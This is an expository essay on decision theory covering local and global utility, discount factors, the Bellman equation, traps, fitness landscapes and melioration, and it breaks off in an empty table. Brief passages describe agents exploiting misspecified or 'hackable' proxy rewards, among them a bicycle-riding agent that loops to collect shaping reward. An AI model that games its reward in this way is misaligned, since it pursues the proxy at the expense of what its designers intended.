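# Local and global utility, and how rational agents explore what is valuable

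## What local and global utility mean

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, where an agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Its central tool is utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent should prefer. When one choice leads to another, we can distinguish local from global utility. The local utility of a situation is what the agent gets in it or in the steps immediately around it. The global utility is the utility of the agent's whole course through time, including that situation. A drug can have high local utility for an hour but lower global utility because it leaves the agent worse off for a decade, and learning a trade can be worthwhile overall despite low local utility at first. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how to weigh local against global utility, often using the same words for different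 problems.

### States, histories and policies

Suppose a driver is crossing a desert. Her state at a given moment describes everything about her situation that matters to her choices: where she is, what time it is, and how much fuel and water she has left. It leaves out the colour of the car, which doesn't affect her decisions. Her history is the whole sequence of states from departure to arrival or breakdown. Her policy is a rule that determines what she does in each state, such as filling up at any station when the tank is below half.

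A policy and the way the world responds to each action together determine the history or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible history. Russell and Subramanian formalize this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* with one function that gives the next state from the present state and action, and another that determines how much of the state the agent observes. For example, a car's fuel level is part of the state, but a driver with a broken fuel gauge can't read it and has to act on what she has observed so far.

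A utility function gives each state or history a number. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite sequence of actions and observations. The driver might give 1 to any trip that ends at home before dark and 0 to all the rest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions, then some utility function represents them, meaning the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of that function are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so a utility of 7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) extends this point to reward, where the numbers also get their meaning from the preferences they represent.

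### Reward, value and discounting

Reward is the part of utility that belongs to a single state or step. For the driver, it might be minus the time and money she spends on that step. The value of a state is the total reward she can expect from that state on, under a given policy. Reward and value can easily differ. Stopping at a petrol station has a low reward because she has to queue and pay, but it has a high value if there is no other station for two hundred miles.

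The usual way to total up rewards is to multiply each by a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one. Course slides from the University of Washington give an example with γ at 0.5, where the rewards 1, 2, 3 in that order are worth 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 and the same rewards in reverse order are worth 4.25. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the rewards never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

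Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to agents that learn from reward by trial and error, explains discounting later payoffs as mathematically the simplest way to handle an interaction with no fixed end. This mathematical convenience leaves open whether a rational agent has any reason to care less about a payoff because it comes later.

### Home, Spring and Ridge

In a simple invented world, an agent starts at Home, where it receives a reward of 3 per step for as long as it stays. It can leave for Spring, which gives 10 on entry and 1 every step after that, or for Ridge, which gives −2 per step for three steps and 8 every step after that. Once it leaves Home, it can't return, and it can't move between Spring and Ridge.

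| Choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Every later step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at Home | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Go to Spring | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to Ridge | −2 | −2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |

The three place names cover seven states. The first and fourth steps on Ridge are different states because what lies ahead of the agent differs, and so are entering Spring and staying there. The agent has a choice only at Home, so only three policies assign one fixed action to each state: stay, go to Spring, or go to Ridge. A plan such as "stay ten steps, then try Ridge" would need the state to include a step count. Spring gives the most reward at step 1, Home at steps 2 and 3, and Ridge from step 4 on, so the right choice depends on how the agent should weigh early steps against late ones.

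### When a sum of rewards is enough

In that world, the utility of a history is the sum of its step rewards, discounted or not, but many reasonable utility functions have another form. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.4*, a textbook problem, defines the utility of a history as the highest reward in any one of its states. A mountaineer who judged a career by its highest summit would have this kind of utility function. Early in the career, a 5,000-metre peak would be worth more than a 4,000-metre one, but after an 8,000-metre summit neither would add anything.

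A plain or discounted sum cannot reproduce this, because adding the same first step to the start of two histories never changes which has the higher sum, as long as γ is above 0. The University of Washington slides give the textbook converse, which is that if a common first step never changes an agent's preference between two reward sequences, the only possible utilities are the plain sum and the discounted sum.

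Other counterexamples come from rules that link one step to another. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express some tasks. One of their cases has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Similarly, a guard might be allowed to patrol by the north or south path on Monday, and again on Tuesday, but not to use the same path twice. Together, the two permitted plans collect four rewards: Monday north, Monday south, Tuesday north and Tuesday south. The two forbidden plans together collect the same four, so the permitted plans cannot both earn more than both forbidden ones, whatever the rewards are. Including Monday's path in Tuesday's state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalize repeating it.

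*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) traces a different failure to the fixed discount factor. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigned the low, middle and high paths utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and assigned further utilities to routes that include jumps. With γ fixed at 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes give the low and middle paths utilities of −30 and −20 instead of 100 and 0, reversing their order. The same reversal occurs at every fixed γ below 1. Pitis's solution is to let the discount factor vary with the state and action. It may sometimes exceed 1, provided that rewards are still discounted over the long run.

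The most complete answer is in Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences over whole histories that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Turning these into rewards is then trivial in one way: credit each step with the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the right total. The catch is that computing such a reward can take a memory of everything that has happened. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they proved, the preferences must meet a fifth condition, and meeting it is also enough. Where a history begins with step t and continues as h, its utility u must have the form

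u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Putting a step before two possible futures may shrink the gap in utility between them only by a factor that depends on that step alone. The mountaineer breaks this rule because the same step would need two different factors. Climbing an 8,000-metre summit first removes the gap between futures that peak at 4,000 and 5,000 metres, which requires a factor of 0, but doesn't change the gap between futures that peak at 8,200 and 8,400 metres, which requires a factor of 1.

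The essay *Utility versus Reward function* proves that history-based rewards and utilities are interchangeable when the agent knows how many steps remain, but that converting between them can fail when there is no last step. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent takes the same action forever and 0 if it ever takes a different one. The essay's method sets the reward for each step to the change in expected utility, assuming the agent will follow some default policy afterwards. If the default policy eventually switches actions, expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and an agent that maximises reward has no reason to keep repeating the action. A default policy that never switches would fix this case, so the example is stronger evidence against the method than against reward in general.

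Sometimes no policy is best. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and zero if it never takes it. Whenever the agent plans to act, it could get more by waiting one more step. The paper excludes such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utility.

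### Three meanings of "local" and "global"

Most often, "local" means now and "global" means the whole future. The 10 that an agent receives on entering Spring is local in this sense. Barto notes that acting to maximise immediate reward "can reduce access to future rewards" and so lower the long-run total. This sense covers the questions of how a place can give a high immediate reward but a low total, how an informed agent should trade one against the other, and how people handle such trades in experiments.

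In optimisation, "local" and "global" describe how widely the agent looks among its options, not how long it waits for the results. Lecture notes from UC Berkeley describe hill climbing, the simplest kind of local search, in which the agent moves from its current state to a neighbouring one that scores higher and stops when there is none. No neighbouring state scores higher than the stopping point, but the best state anywhere may score far higher. An engineer who improves a bridge design by small changes can end up at such a point even if she scores every version over the bridge's full lifetime. The question of how far to explore regions of unknown utility uses "local" and "global" in this sense, and an agent that knew only the first few steps of Ridge would face that question.

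"Local" can also describe a utility function that is correct on familiar states and wrong elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she trains a system to recognise those and writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot meets lava, the recogniser has no category for it and assigns an arbitrary label, which produces an arbitrary reward, so the robot may drive straight in. Planning further ahead or comparing more routes would not help, because the robot would still evaluate every route with the wrong reward function. This meaning of "local" matters for whether a utility function stays correct in a new domain, whether the agent can tell, and what it should do while unsure. Regions that change what the agent values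 also involve time, because the agent may end up with a different utility function from the one it used to choose.

In a fourth use, which belongs to a different subject, *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari) contrasts each agent's private utility with the "world utility" of the group.

### Misspecified and intended utility

The lava story assumes that Alice's reward is wrong relative to an intended utility function, the one that the agent or its designer would endorse as correct. A utility function is misspecified if it ranks some available outcomes differently from the intended one. Doubling every figure doesn't make a function misspecified, because the rankings stay the same. Errors about unavailable outcomes don't count either. Suppose someone recorded Ridge's later rewards as 8 per step when the intended figure was −8. The error is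 harmless while the agent can reach only Home and Spring, but the function becomes misspecified once the agent can also reach Ridge.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the contrast in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A true reward function represents the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent maximises a proxy that only approximates it, and the true function then scores the resulting policy. They hold that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so some gap always remains, but note that most examples of agents exploiting such gaps in earlier work were benign. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a stricter test from 2022, under which a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. Misspecification as defined here is broader because it includes ties. For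 example, a reward that leaves out lava is misspecified because it would rate a path across lava the same as an equally long path across dirt.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish cases where the agent's own goals set the standard from cases where a designer's goals do. The designer may observe things the agent cannot. Abel and colleagues study the designer's case, in which Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward to convey it to Bob, the learner. If Bob earns high reward by doing something other than the task, the reward failed to convey what Alice wanted, and she can at least judge whether that has happened.

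A person has no designer to consult, so the standard usually proposed is what they would value after reflection, with better information and a clearer head. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* calls this view "idealizing subjectivism" and argues that it has problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Indeterminacy is the most pressing of these for a theory of error, because if different ways of reflecting would lead the same person to different values, there may be no single function for the present one to fall short of. The essay concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the view is ill-suited to supplying a privileged and authoritative standard. Many ordinary mistakes can be identified without one. Someone who moves abroad for a salary and finds that they had failed to consider friendship was wrong by any standard they would take seriously. The case for calling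 a person's utility function misspecified is strong where every plausible way of reflecting agrees, and it weakens as they diverge. Designers are in the same position more often than the formal models suggest. Alice had never thought about lava, so her "intended" penalty for it also depends on what she would say if someone asked.

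## How a region can be rewarding now and poor overall

An agent with a correct utility function can still settle in a region that is rewarding at first but gives it less utility overall than it could get elsewhere. A better region may lie beyond worse ones, so an agent that only takes steps that immediately increase its utility never reaches it. The agent may also use up whatever makes the region good, or enter a region it can't leave.

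### Obstructed paths

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), treats a population of organisms as what he calls a locally maximising machine, which receives random mutations. The machine accepts a mutation if the first organism to carry it leaves more offspring as a result, and otherwise rejects it. Accepted mutations spread through the population. Each one changes the organism, and so which later mutations would help. Once no available mutation would help, the population has reached a local maximum and stops there.

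A globally maximising machine can also wait, which means turning down an improvement that would prevent a larger one. And it can use an indirect strategy, which means accepting a loss that makes a larger gain possible. Elster illustrates both with three forms of a protein, A, B and C, where the genetic code allows only some one-step mutations between them. The fitness figures here are invented, but the order of the three forms is his.

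| Case | Fitness of A (the start) | Fitness of B | Fitness of C | Possible one-step mutations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 5 | 7 | 9 | A to B, A to C |
| Indirect strategy | 5 | 3 | 9 | A to B, B to C |

When waiting is needed, B and C are both one mutation away from A, but no single mutation leads from B to C. If B appears first, it spreads, and the population improves immediately but stays at 7 when it could have reached 9. When an indirect strategy is needed, the only route to C runs through B, but selection removes B whenever it appears, so the population stays at 5. In this case, the region that is rewarding now is A itself, because everything next to it is worse.

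Elster argues that natural selection can neither wait nor use indirect strategies, while people do both. His simplest example of an indirect strategy is investment, in which people consume less now to consume more later. Ridge, in the invented world of Home, Spring and Ridge, has the same form, since three steps at −2 lead to 8 per step afterward. One of Elster's examples of waiting is the patent system, which slows the spread of today's inventions so that there will be more of them later. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), he adds the drinker who leaves a good wine to age and the person who turns down an acceptable spouse in the hope of a better one. He also notes that the better spouse may never come along, and that a step backward makes sense only if the agent can survive it and the later gain outweighs the loss.

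Elster's claim about natural selection is a presumption, and he allows exceptions. He accepts that populations sometimes reach a global maximum, but says that no general mechanism takes them there, so anyone who thinks it has happened must show it for the particular case. With people he reverses the burden of proof, so a failure to maximise globally needs explaining. His model also assumes small mutations and a constant environment. When the environment changes, a structure that evolved for one purpose may turn out to serve another, and a population can then reach a peak it couldn't reach before, though only by chance. In the later book he concedes that inferior forms don't die out at once. Some organisms with the poor form B may live long enough to produce C, if the right mutation arrives before B disappears.

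### Why interactions multiply peaks

How often a climber gets stuck depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Suppose a workshop uses metric bolts and nuts, and switching both to imperial sizes would be an improvement. Changing only one gives a pair that doesn't fit, so a workshop that changes one part at a time, and only for the better, will stay metric. If the value of each part didn't depend on the other, the workshop could improve them separately and always reach the best pair.

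The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues proposed in the late 1980s, lets a researcher vary how much the parts of a genome interact. A genome has N positions, or loci, and in the simplest version each can be one of two types. Each locus's contribution to fitness depends on its own type and on the types of K other loci. The genome's fitness is the sum of these contributions.

Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, describe the two extremes. When K is 0, no locus affects any other, and choosing the better type at each locus leads to the single peak. When K is N − 1, every contribution depends on the whole genome, so changing one locus changes all of them and neighbouring genomes have unrelated fitness. The expected number of peaks is then easy to work out. A genome is a peak if it is fitter than its N neighbours, and each of these N + 1 genomes is equally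 likely to be the fittest. With 2ᴺ genomes in all, the expected number of peaks is

2ᴺ / (N + 1),

which is about 93 for 10 loci and about 50,000 for 20.

Most of these peaks are poor, because a peak only has to score higher than its neighbours. Suppose K is N − 1, there are 100 loci, and the contributions follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0. An average peak then scores about 0.25 per locus, while the best genome scores about 1.15. Chen and Tang proved that if K is any fixed share of N, the best score per locus approaches √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, as N grows. So with this much interaction the best outcome stays just as good, but a climber is likely to stop well short of it. Chen and Tang also cite a laboratory experiment in which only 74 of the 514 peaks identified had high fitness.

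Moving from one high peak to another is hard as well. Chen and Tang showed that the landscape contains exponentially many genomes with nearly maximal fitness that differ at about half their loci. As the required fitness approaches the maximum, no path of small changes between these genomes stays at the required level. At a lower required fitness, such paths usually exist if K is small enough relative to N.

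Real landscapes can be very rugged too. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) studied three bacterial proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to DNA. For each protein, the researchers measured how strongly more than 30,000 variants of the binding site regulated a nearby gene, and they found over 2,000 peaks. In their simulations, about 10% of evolving populations reached a peak of strong regulation, more than on comparable random landscapes. Some peaks are much easier to reach than others. For another bacterial protein, *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* reports that steady improvement could reach some high peaks from just one variant and others from as many as 52.5% of variants.

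Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, found evidence that reaching a better protein requires a step down in fitness less often than a simple model implies, whereas Elster thought it quite plausible that every route would require one. Wu, Dai and colleagues tested nearly every combination of amino acids at four sites of one protein, a space of 160,000 variants. From these they sampled about 20,000 cases where two changes together raised fitness but either one alone lowered it. In more than 40% of those cases, fitness could rise at every step if one of the two sites temporarily held a different amino acid.

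Despite the word "indirect" in the title, these detours aren't indirect strategies in Elster's sense, because they never require a loss. They do show that considering only a few of a climber's possible moves can make it look more stuck than it is. The study measured the protein's stability and binding in a test tube, though, so it can't show how often whole organisms find such detours.

### Depletion

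A place can also get worse because the agent keeps going back to it. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, imagine a person who eats only hamburger and caviar, both free. The person likes hamburger just as much however often they have eaten it lately, but caviar quickly loses its appeal when they eat it often.

Suppose the person always picks whichever food would taste better at that meal. Herrnstein and colleagues call this melioration, which means choosing whatever currently yields most without regard to how the choice changes later yields. Each helping of caviar makes later helpings less enjoyable. The researchers call a side effect that a person ignores and later suffers an "internality", after "externality", the economists' term for a side effect on other people, such as smoke from a factory.

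An example with invented numbers shows how much value a person can lose this way. Suppose a hamburger meal is always worth 4 and a caviar meal is worth 10 − 12c, where c is the share of the person's recent meals that were caviar.

| Share of meals with caviar | Worth of a caviar meal | Worth of a hamburger meal | Average over all meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 4 | 4.00 |
| One quarter | 7 | 4 | 4.75 |
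| One third | 6 | 4 | 4.67 |
| One half | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

A meliorator starts with caviar, which is worth 10 when hamburger is worth 4, and keeps favouring it until it makes up half of all meals. At that point the two foods taste equally good and the average meal is worth 4, the same as if the person had eaten only hamburger. The average is highest when caviar makes up a quarter of meals. The person would then prefer caviar at every meal, but has to eat hamburger at three meals out of four to keep the average that high.

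Herrnstein and colleagues put the same point in terms of two periods, this time with prices and a budget. Let C₁ and H₁ be the amounts of caviar and hamburger eaten in period 1, and C₂ and H₂ the amounts in period 2. The person wants to maximise

U₁(C₁, H₁) + U₂(C₂, H₂, C₁)

without overspending. C₁ appears in both terms because caviar eaten in period 1 affects enjoyment in period 2. At the best affordable diet, a little more or less caviar in period 1 would make no difference to the total. The general condition for C₁ is

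∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ × ∂U₂/∂C₁ = λP.

The first term is what a little more caviar adds to enjoyment now. The derivative in the second term is its effect on enjoyment later, which is negative for caviar. On the right, P is the price of caviar and λ is the utility one more unit of money would bring. The index μ is the weight the person gives to the later effect. At μ = 1 they count it in full and maximise total utility, while at μ = 0 they ignore it and meliorate, so they eat too much caviar in period 1.

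In the numerical example, a person with index μ eats caviar at 1/(2 + 2μ) of meals, which is half of them when μ is 0, a third when μ is 0.5 and a quarter when μ is 1. Someone who gives the later effect half its proper weight (μ = 0.5) still gets an average of 4.67, or eight-ninths of the gain possible from caviar. Partial attention to an internality can therefore help a lot, at least when the decline is as gradual as it is here.

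Eating too much caviar makes it less tempting, which limits the harm. By contrast, the long hours of Herrnstein and colleagues' workaholic spoil time with family and friends, which makes work look better by comparison, so the person works even more. Addiction can have a similar structure, and in laboratory versions of the problem people often meliorate. Unlike the population stuck at B, the caviar eater can recover, because their taste depends on what they have eaten recently and returns after a spell of eating hamburger.

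### Irreversibility

An agent can't recover from some states. *TW-CRL* (2025), a machine-learning paper on working out rewards from demonstrations, considers tasks where the agent must reach a goal. It defines a trap state as a non-goal state from which every action leads to another trap state. The environment usually gives no penalty for entering one, so the agent can't learn from its reward that it has made a mistake.

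*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the agent does. Regret is how much less utility the agent gets than the best policy for that environment would have got. In the paper's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and gets 0 forever, so its regret grows by 1 at every step.

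Kosoy's trap gives low rewards from the start, but a trap can also give a high reward on entry. Entering Spring gives 10, more than any other step in that world, but from step 4 on, an agent that chose Spring gets 7 less per step than one that chose Ridge. The initial 10 can't make up for this loss because the loss never stops growing. Choosing Ridge is just as irreversible, but Ridge isn't a trap because the agent misses nothing better by choosing it.

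Whether a state is a trap also depends on what the agent can do. In Elster's waiting case, B is a trap for a population that can take only single upward steps, but an engineer redesigning the same protein could go back to A or straight to C.

Researchers often rule out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an environment as ergodic if a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other with probability 1. There, they write, "every mistake can be recovered from". Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give a stricter textbook definition, under which any fixed policy must eventually settle into the same set of states wherever the agent starts. They add that a weaker condition is often enough, in which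 the agent can leave every bad state and reach the states where the best policy settles.

Baumann and colleagues also give an example of a risky shortcut. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it leads through a crowd, and on about one trip in a hundred someone there destroys the robot. A single trip earns about 89 points on average by the direct route and 80 by the safe one, so the direct route looks better.

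That comparison assumes that there will always be a robot to make the next trip. A robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before someone destroys it, so its expected total never exceeds 8,910 points. Over the same number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. Direct trips are shorter, so the robot can make more of them in the same time. This delays the point at which the safe route moves ahead but doesn't prevent it.

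Baumann and colleagues focus mainly on a second meaning of "ergodic", in which a reward process is ergodic if one agent's average over an endless history equals the average over many agents at a single moment. Their main counterexample is a betting game. An agent starts with 100 and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. After two tosses it has 225, 90, 90 or 36, each equally likely. The average is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are below 100. As the game goes on, average wealth grows by 5% per toss while the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5%, and almost every player ends up with close to nothing.

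Whether playing this way is a mistake depends on the utility function. An agent whose utility is its amount of money should bet everything, because a few enormous fortunes outweigh all the histories in which it is nearly ruined. Baumann and colleagues reply that a single agent lives through only one history and will almost certainly miss those fortunes. They recommend maximising the long-run growth rate, which in this game amounts to valuing every doubling of wealth equally. By that standard, the agent should bet a quarter of its wealth on each toss, and its wealth will typically grow by about 0.6% per toss. Their recommendation replaces the agent's objective, which is unnecessary for the robot because its expected total is already higher on the safe route over a long enough run.

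Researchers can also miss traps when they assess an agent's performance. One common standard compares an agent's policy with the best one available from its current position. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap can meet this standard perfectly, since it has no better option from there. Kosoy's regret measure counts entering the trap as a mistake, because it compares the agent with a policy that never entered it.

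### Looking ahead, rationing and staying out

To get past an obstructed path, an agent has to look beyond the nearest options and be able to bear worse states on the way. Even a very capable planner can look only a limited distance ahead. According to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), deciding whether the best genome in an NK landscape exceeds a given fitness is NP-complete when K is 2 or more. No known method can therefore answer the question in a manageable time for every large landscape. An agent may have to settle for a good peak without knowing whether there is a better one.

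Foresight helps the caviar eater too, but there is no better place for them to find, so they need to eat caviar less often instead. Giving it up altogether would be as bad as overeating it, since the average meal is worth 4 either way.

Rationing works much less well against a trap, because a single entry can't be undone. Even if the robot took the direct route on one trip in ten, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trips. On a long job it should avoid the crowd completely. But an agent that refused every irreversible step would be too cautious, because it would never leave Home for Ridge.

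## Weighing immediate against long-run utility in a known world

An agent at Home that knows every reward in advance still has to decide whether a reward of 10 on entering Spring makes up for missing 8 per step on Ridge. To compare them, it needs a single number for each act that combines the act's immediate reward with the rewards it leads to.

### The Bellman equation

In the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, every term after the first contains γ, so we can rewrite the sum as

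r₁ + γ × (r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …).

The bracket is the value of the state the agent reaches after the first step. The worth of an act is therefore its reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. If s is the present state, a is an act and s′ is the state that follows, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) among the acts available in s.

E is the average over next states, weighted by their probabilities. Q is the value of an act if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards, and V is the value of a state under the best policy. Together the two lines make up the Bellman equation. It lets an agent compare acts one step at a time without listing whole histories, because V(s′) already includes the value of everything that comes later.

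The equation is this simple only for an agent that cares about nothing but its expected total. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) considers an agent that also dislikes risk. Discounting shrinks later stakes, which weakens the agent's aversion to risk, so the best act in the same state can change from one step to the next.

### Working backwards

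To use the equation, an agent must know the next state's value before it can calculate the present one's. Backward induction solves this by starting at the last step and working back. Suppose the world of Home, Spring and Ridge ends after a known number of steps, and the agent doesn't discount. With one step left, it should go to Spring for 10. With two left, staying at Home and then going to Spring gives 13, while going immediately gives 11. Waiting at Home until the last step remains the best plan with up to seven steps left, at which point it gives 28 and going to Ridge gives 26. With eight left, going to Ridge gives 34 and waiting gives 31, so the agent should leave for Ridge immediately.

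Without a deadline, the agent can start from the states that repeat forever. From the fourth step on, Ridge has a value v = 8 + γv, which is 80 when γ is 0.9. The third step is then worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70, the second −2 + 0.9 × 70 = 61, and the first −2 + 0.9 × 61 = 52.9. Staying in Spring is worth 10, so going there is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Staying at Home forever is worth 30. The agent should go to Ridge immediately, because one more step at Home would reduce the total to 3 + 0.9 × 52.9, or about 50.6.

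| Discount factor | Home | Spring | Ridge | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 11 | −1.5 | Spring |
| 0.785 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.2 | Home |
| 0.9 | 30 | 19 | 52.9 | Ridge |
| 0.99 | 300 | 109 | 770.3 | Ridge |

Multiplying each value by 1 − γ makes it easy to see where the best choice changes. Home becomes 3, Spring becomes 10 − 9γ and Ridge becomes 10γ³ − 2. Spring and Home are equal when γ is 7/9, or about 0.778. Home and Ridge are equal when γ³ is 1/2, which makes γ about 0.794. Spring is best when γ is below 0.778, Home is best between 0.778 and 0.794, and Ridge is best above 0.794.

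An agent that considers only immediate reward always goes to Spring. This does no harm when the extra immediate reward is at least as large as the discounted future value the agent gives up. Spring's immediate reward is 12 higher than Ridge's, but when γ is 0.9, the agent gives up 0.9 × (61 − 10) = 45.9 by going there, so Ridge is the better choice. If an act doesn't affect later states or options, the agent gives up no future value and can safely take the highest immediate reward. For example, a traveller buying a sandwich at a station she will never visit again can usually pick the one she'd enjoy most.

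### What could justify a discount factor

The choice between Spring and Ridge depends on γ, so an agent needs a reason for the γ it uses. It could base γ on an interest rate. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, write the discount factor as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is an interest rate. Ridge is then best when the rate is below 26% per step, and Spring is best when it is above 28.6%. If the rewards are money and the agent can borrow and lend freely at 5%, it should choose Ridge even if it wants to spend now, because it can borrow against its later income. This argument works only for things people can trade over time, which rules out rewards such as good health.

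Another possible reason to discount later rewards is that the agent may not be there to receive them. If every step has the same chance, 1 − γ, of being the last, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. A 10% risk per step corresponds to a γ of 0.9, and Ridge remains the best choice unless the risk exceeds about 20.6%. This equivalence requires the risk to be the same whatever the agent does. For the delivery robot that could go through a crowd or around it, only the route through the crowd was dangerous. A single discount factor for both routes would hide that difference, so the robot's planner should treat destruction as a state with no further reward.

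Some agents may simply care less about rewards that come later. An agent with a γ of 0.5 chooses Spring, and from the fourth step on it gets 1 per step when it could have had 8. Looking ahead from that step, it would value Ridge's remaining rewards at 16 and Spring's at 2. The objection to this preference is that Ridge's 8 is no smaller when it arrives. The agent is at least consistent, since it would choose Spring again if someone put it back at Home. But an agent with any other constant γ would be just as consistent, so consistency can't justify 0.5 in particular, and mathematical convenience can't either.

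An agent that is patient enough can choose the best policy without knowing its exact discount factor. Pitera and Stettner explain that when there are finitely many states and acts, the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The running example has three. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the number of segments is finite because the values of any two fixed policies can cross only finitely often as γ changes. Above the last relevant crossing, the best policy stays the same up to 1. Such a policy is called "Blackwell optimal", after the statistician David Blackwell. In the running example, it is to go to Ridge.

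In larger problems the last crossing can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite cases with n states where 1/(1 − γ) at the last crossing is on the order of 2 to the power n/3. With 60 states that is about a million, which puts the crossing near γ = 0.999999. Computing the best policy also takes more work as 1/(1 − γ) grows, so planning for an extremely patient agent can require a lot of computation.

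### Average reward per step

An agent can also maximise its average reward per step over an endless history, without discounting. The averages are 3 for Home, 1 for Spring and 8 for Ridge. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that this suits tasks with no natural end better than discounting does, partly because most methods for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

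However, an average over an endless history ignores anything that happens for a limited time. If the agent lost 2,000 instead of 2 on each of Ridge's first three steps, Ridge's average would still be 8. An agent that spent a million steps at Home before leaving for Ridge would also average 8, so this measure gives it no reason to leave now. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that a policy with the best average need not be Blackwell optimal, while Blackwell optimal policies also keep down the losses along the way.

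A discount factor just below 1 can therefore combine the two aims. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that for every finite decision problem, some factor below 1 is high enough that the resulting policies also have the best long-run average. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same idea to train AI systems to reach correct answers in shorter responses. Among the policies that succeed most often, a factor close enough to 1 selects those with the shortest responses. A lower factor might select a policy that responds more briefly but fails more often.

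### Potential-based shaping

An agent that looks only one step ahead would choose Ridge if the first reward there included enough of the later reward. Adding rewards to guide an agent this way is called shaping, and it can go wrong. In 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal instead rode in a loop, collecting the same extra reward repeatedly.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in 1999, which Wiewiora (2003) describes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, much as a map gives every place a height. For moving from s to s′, the agent gets an extra reward of

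F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole history that starts in s₀, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded and the history never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. The cyclist no longer benefits from riding in a circle, because it loses on one side of the loop whatever it gains on the other.

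If each state's potential is its value under the best policy and γ is 0.9, the shaped rewards at Home are as follows.

| Act | Reward | 0.9 × value of next state | Value of Home | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
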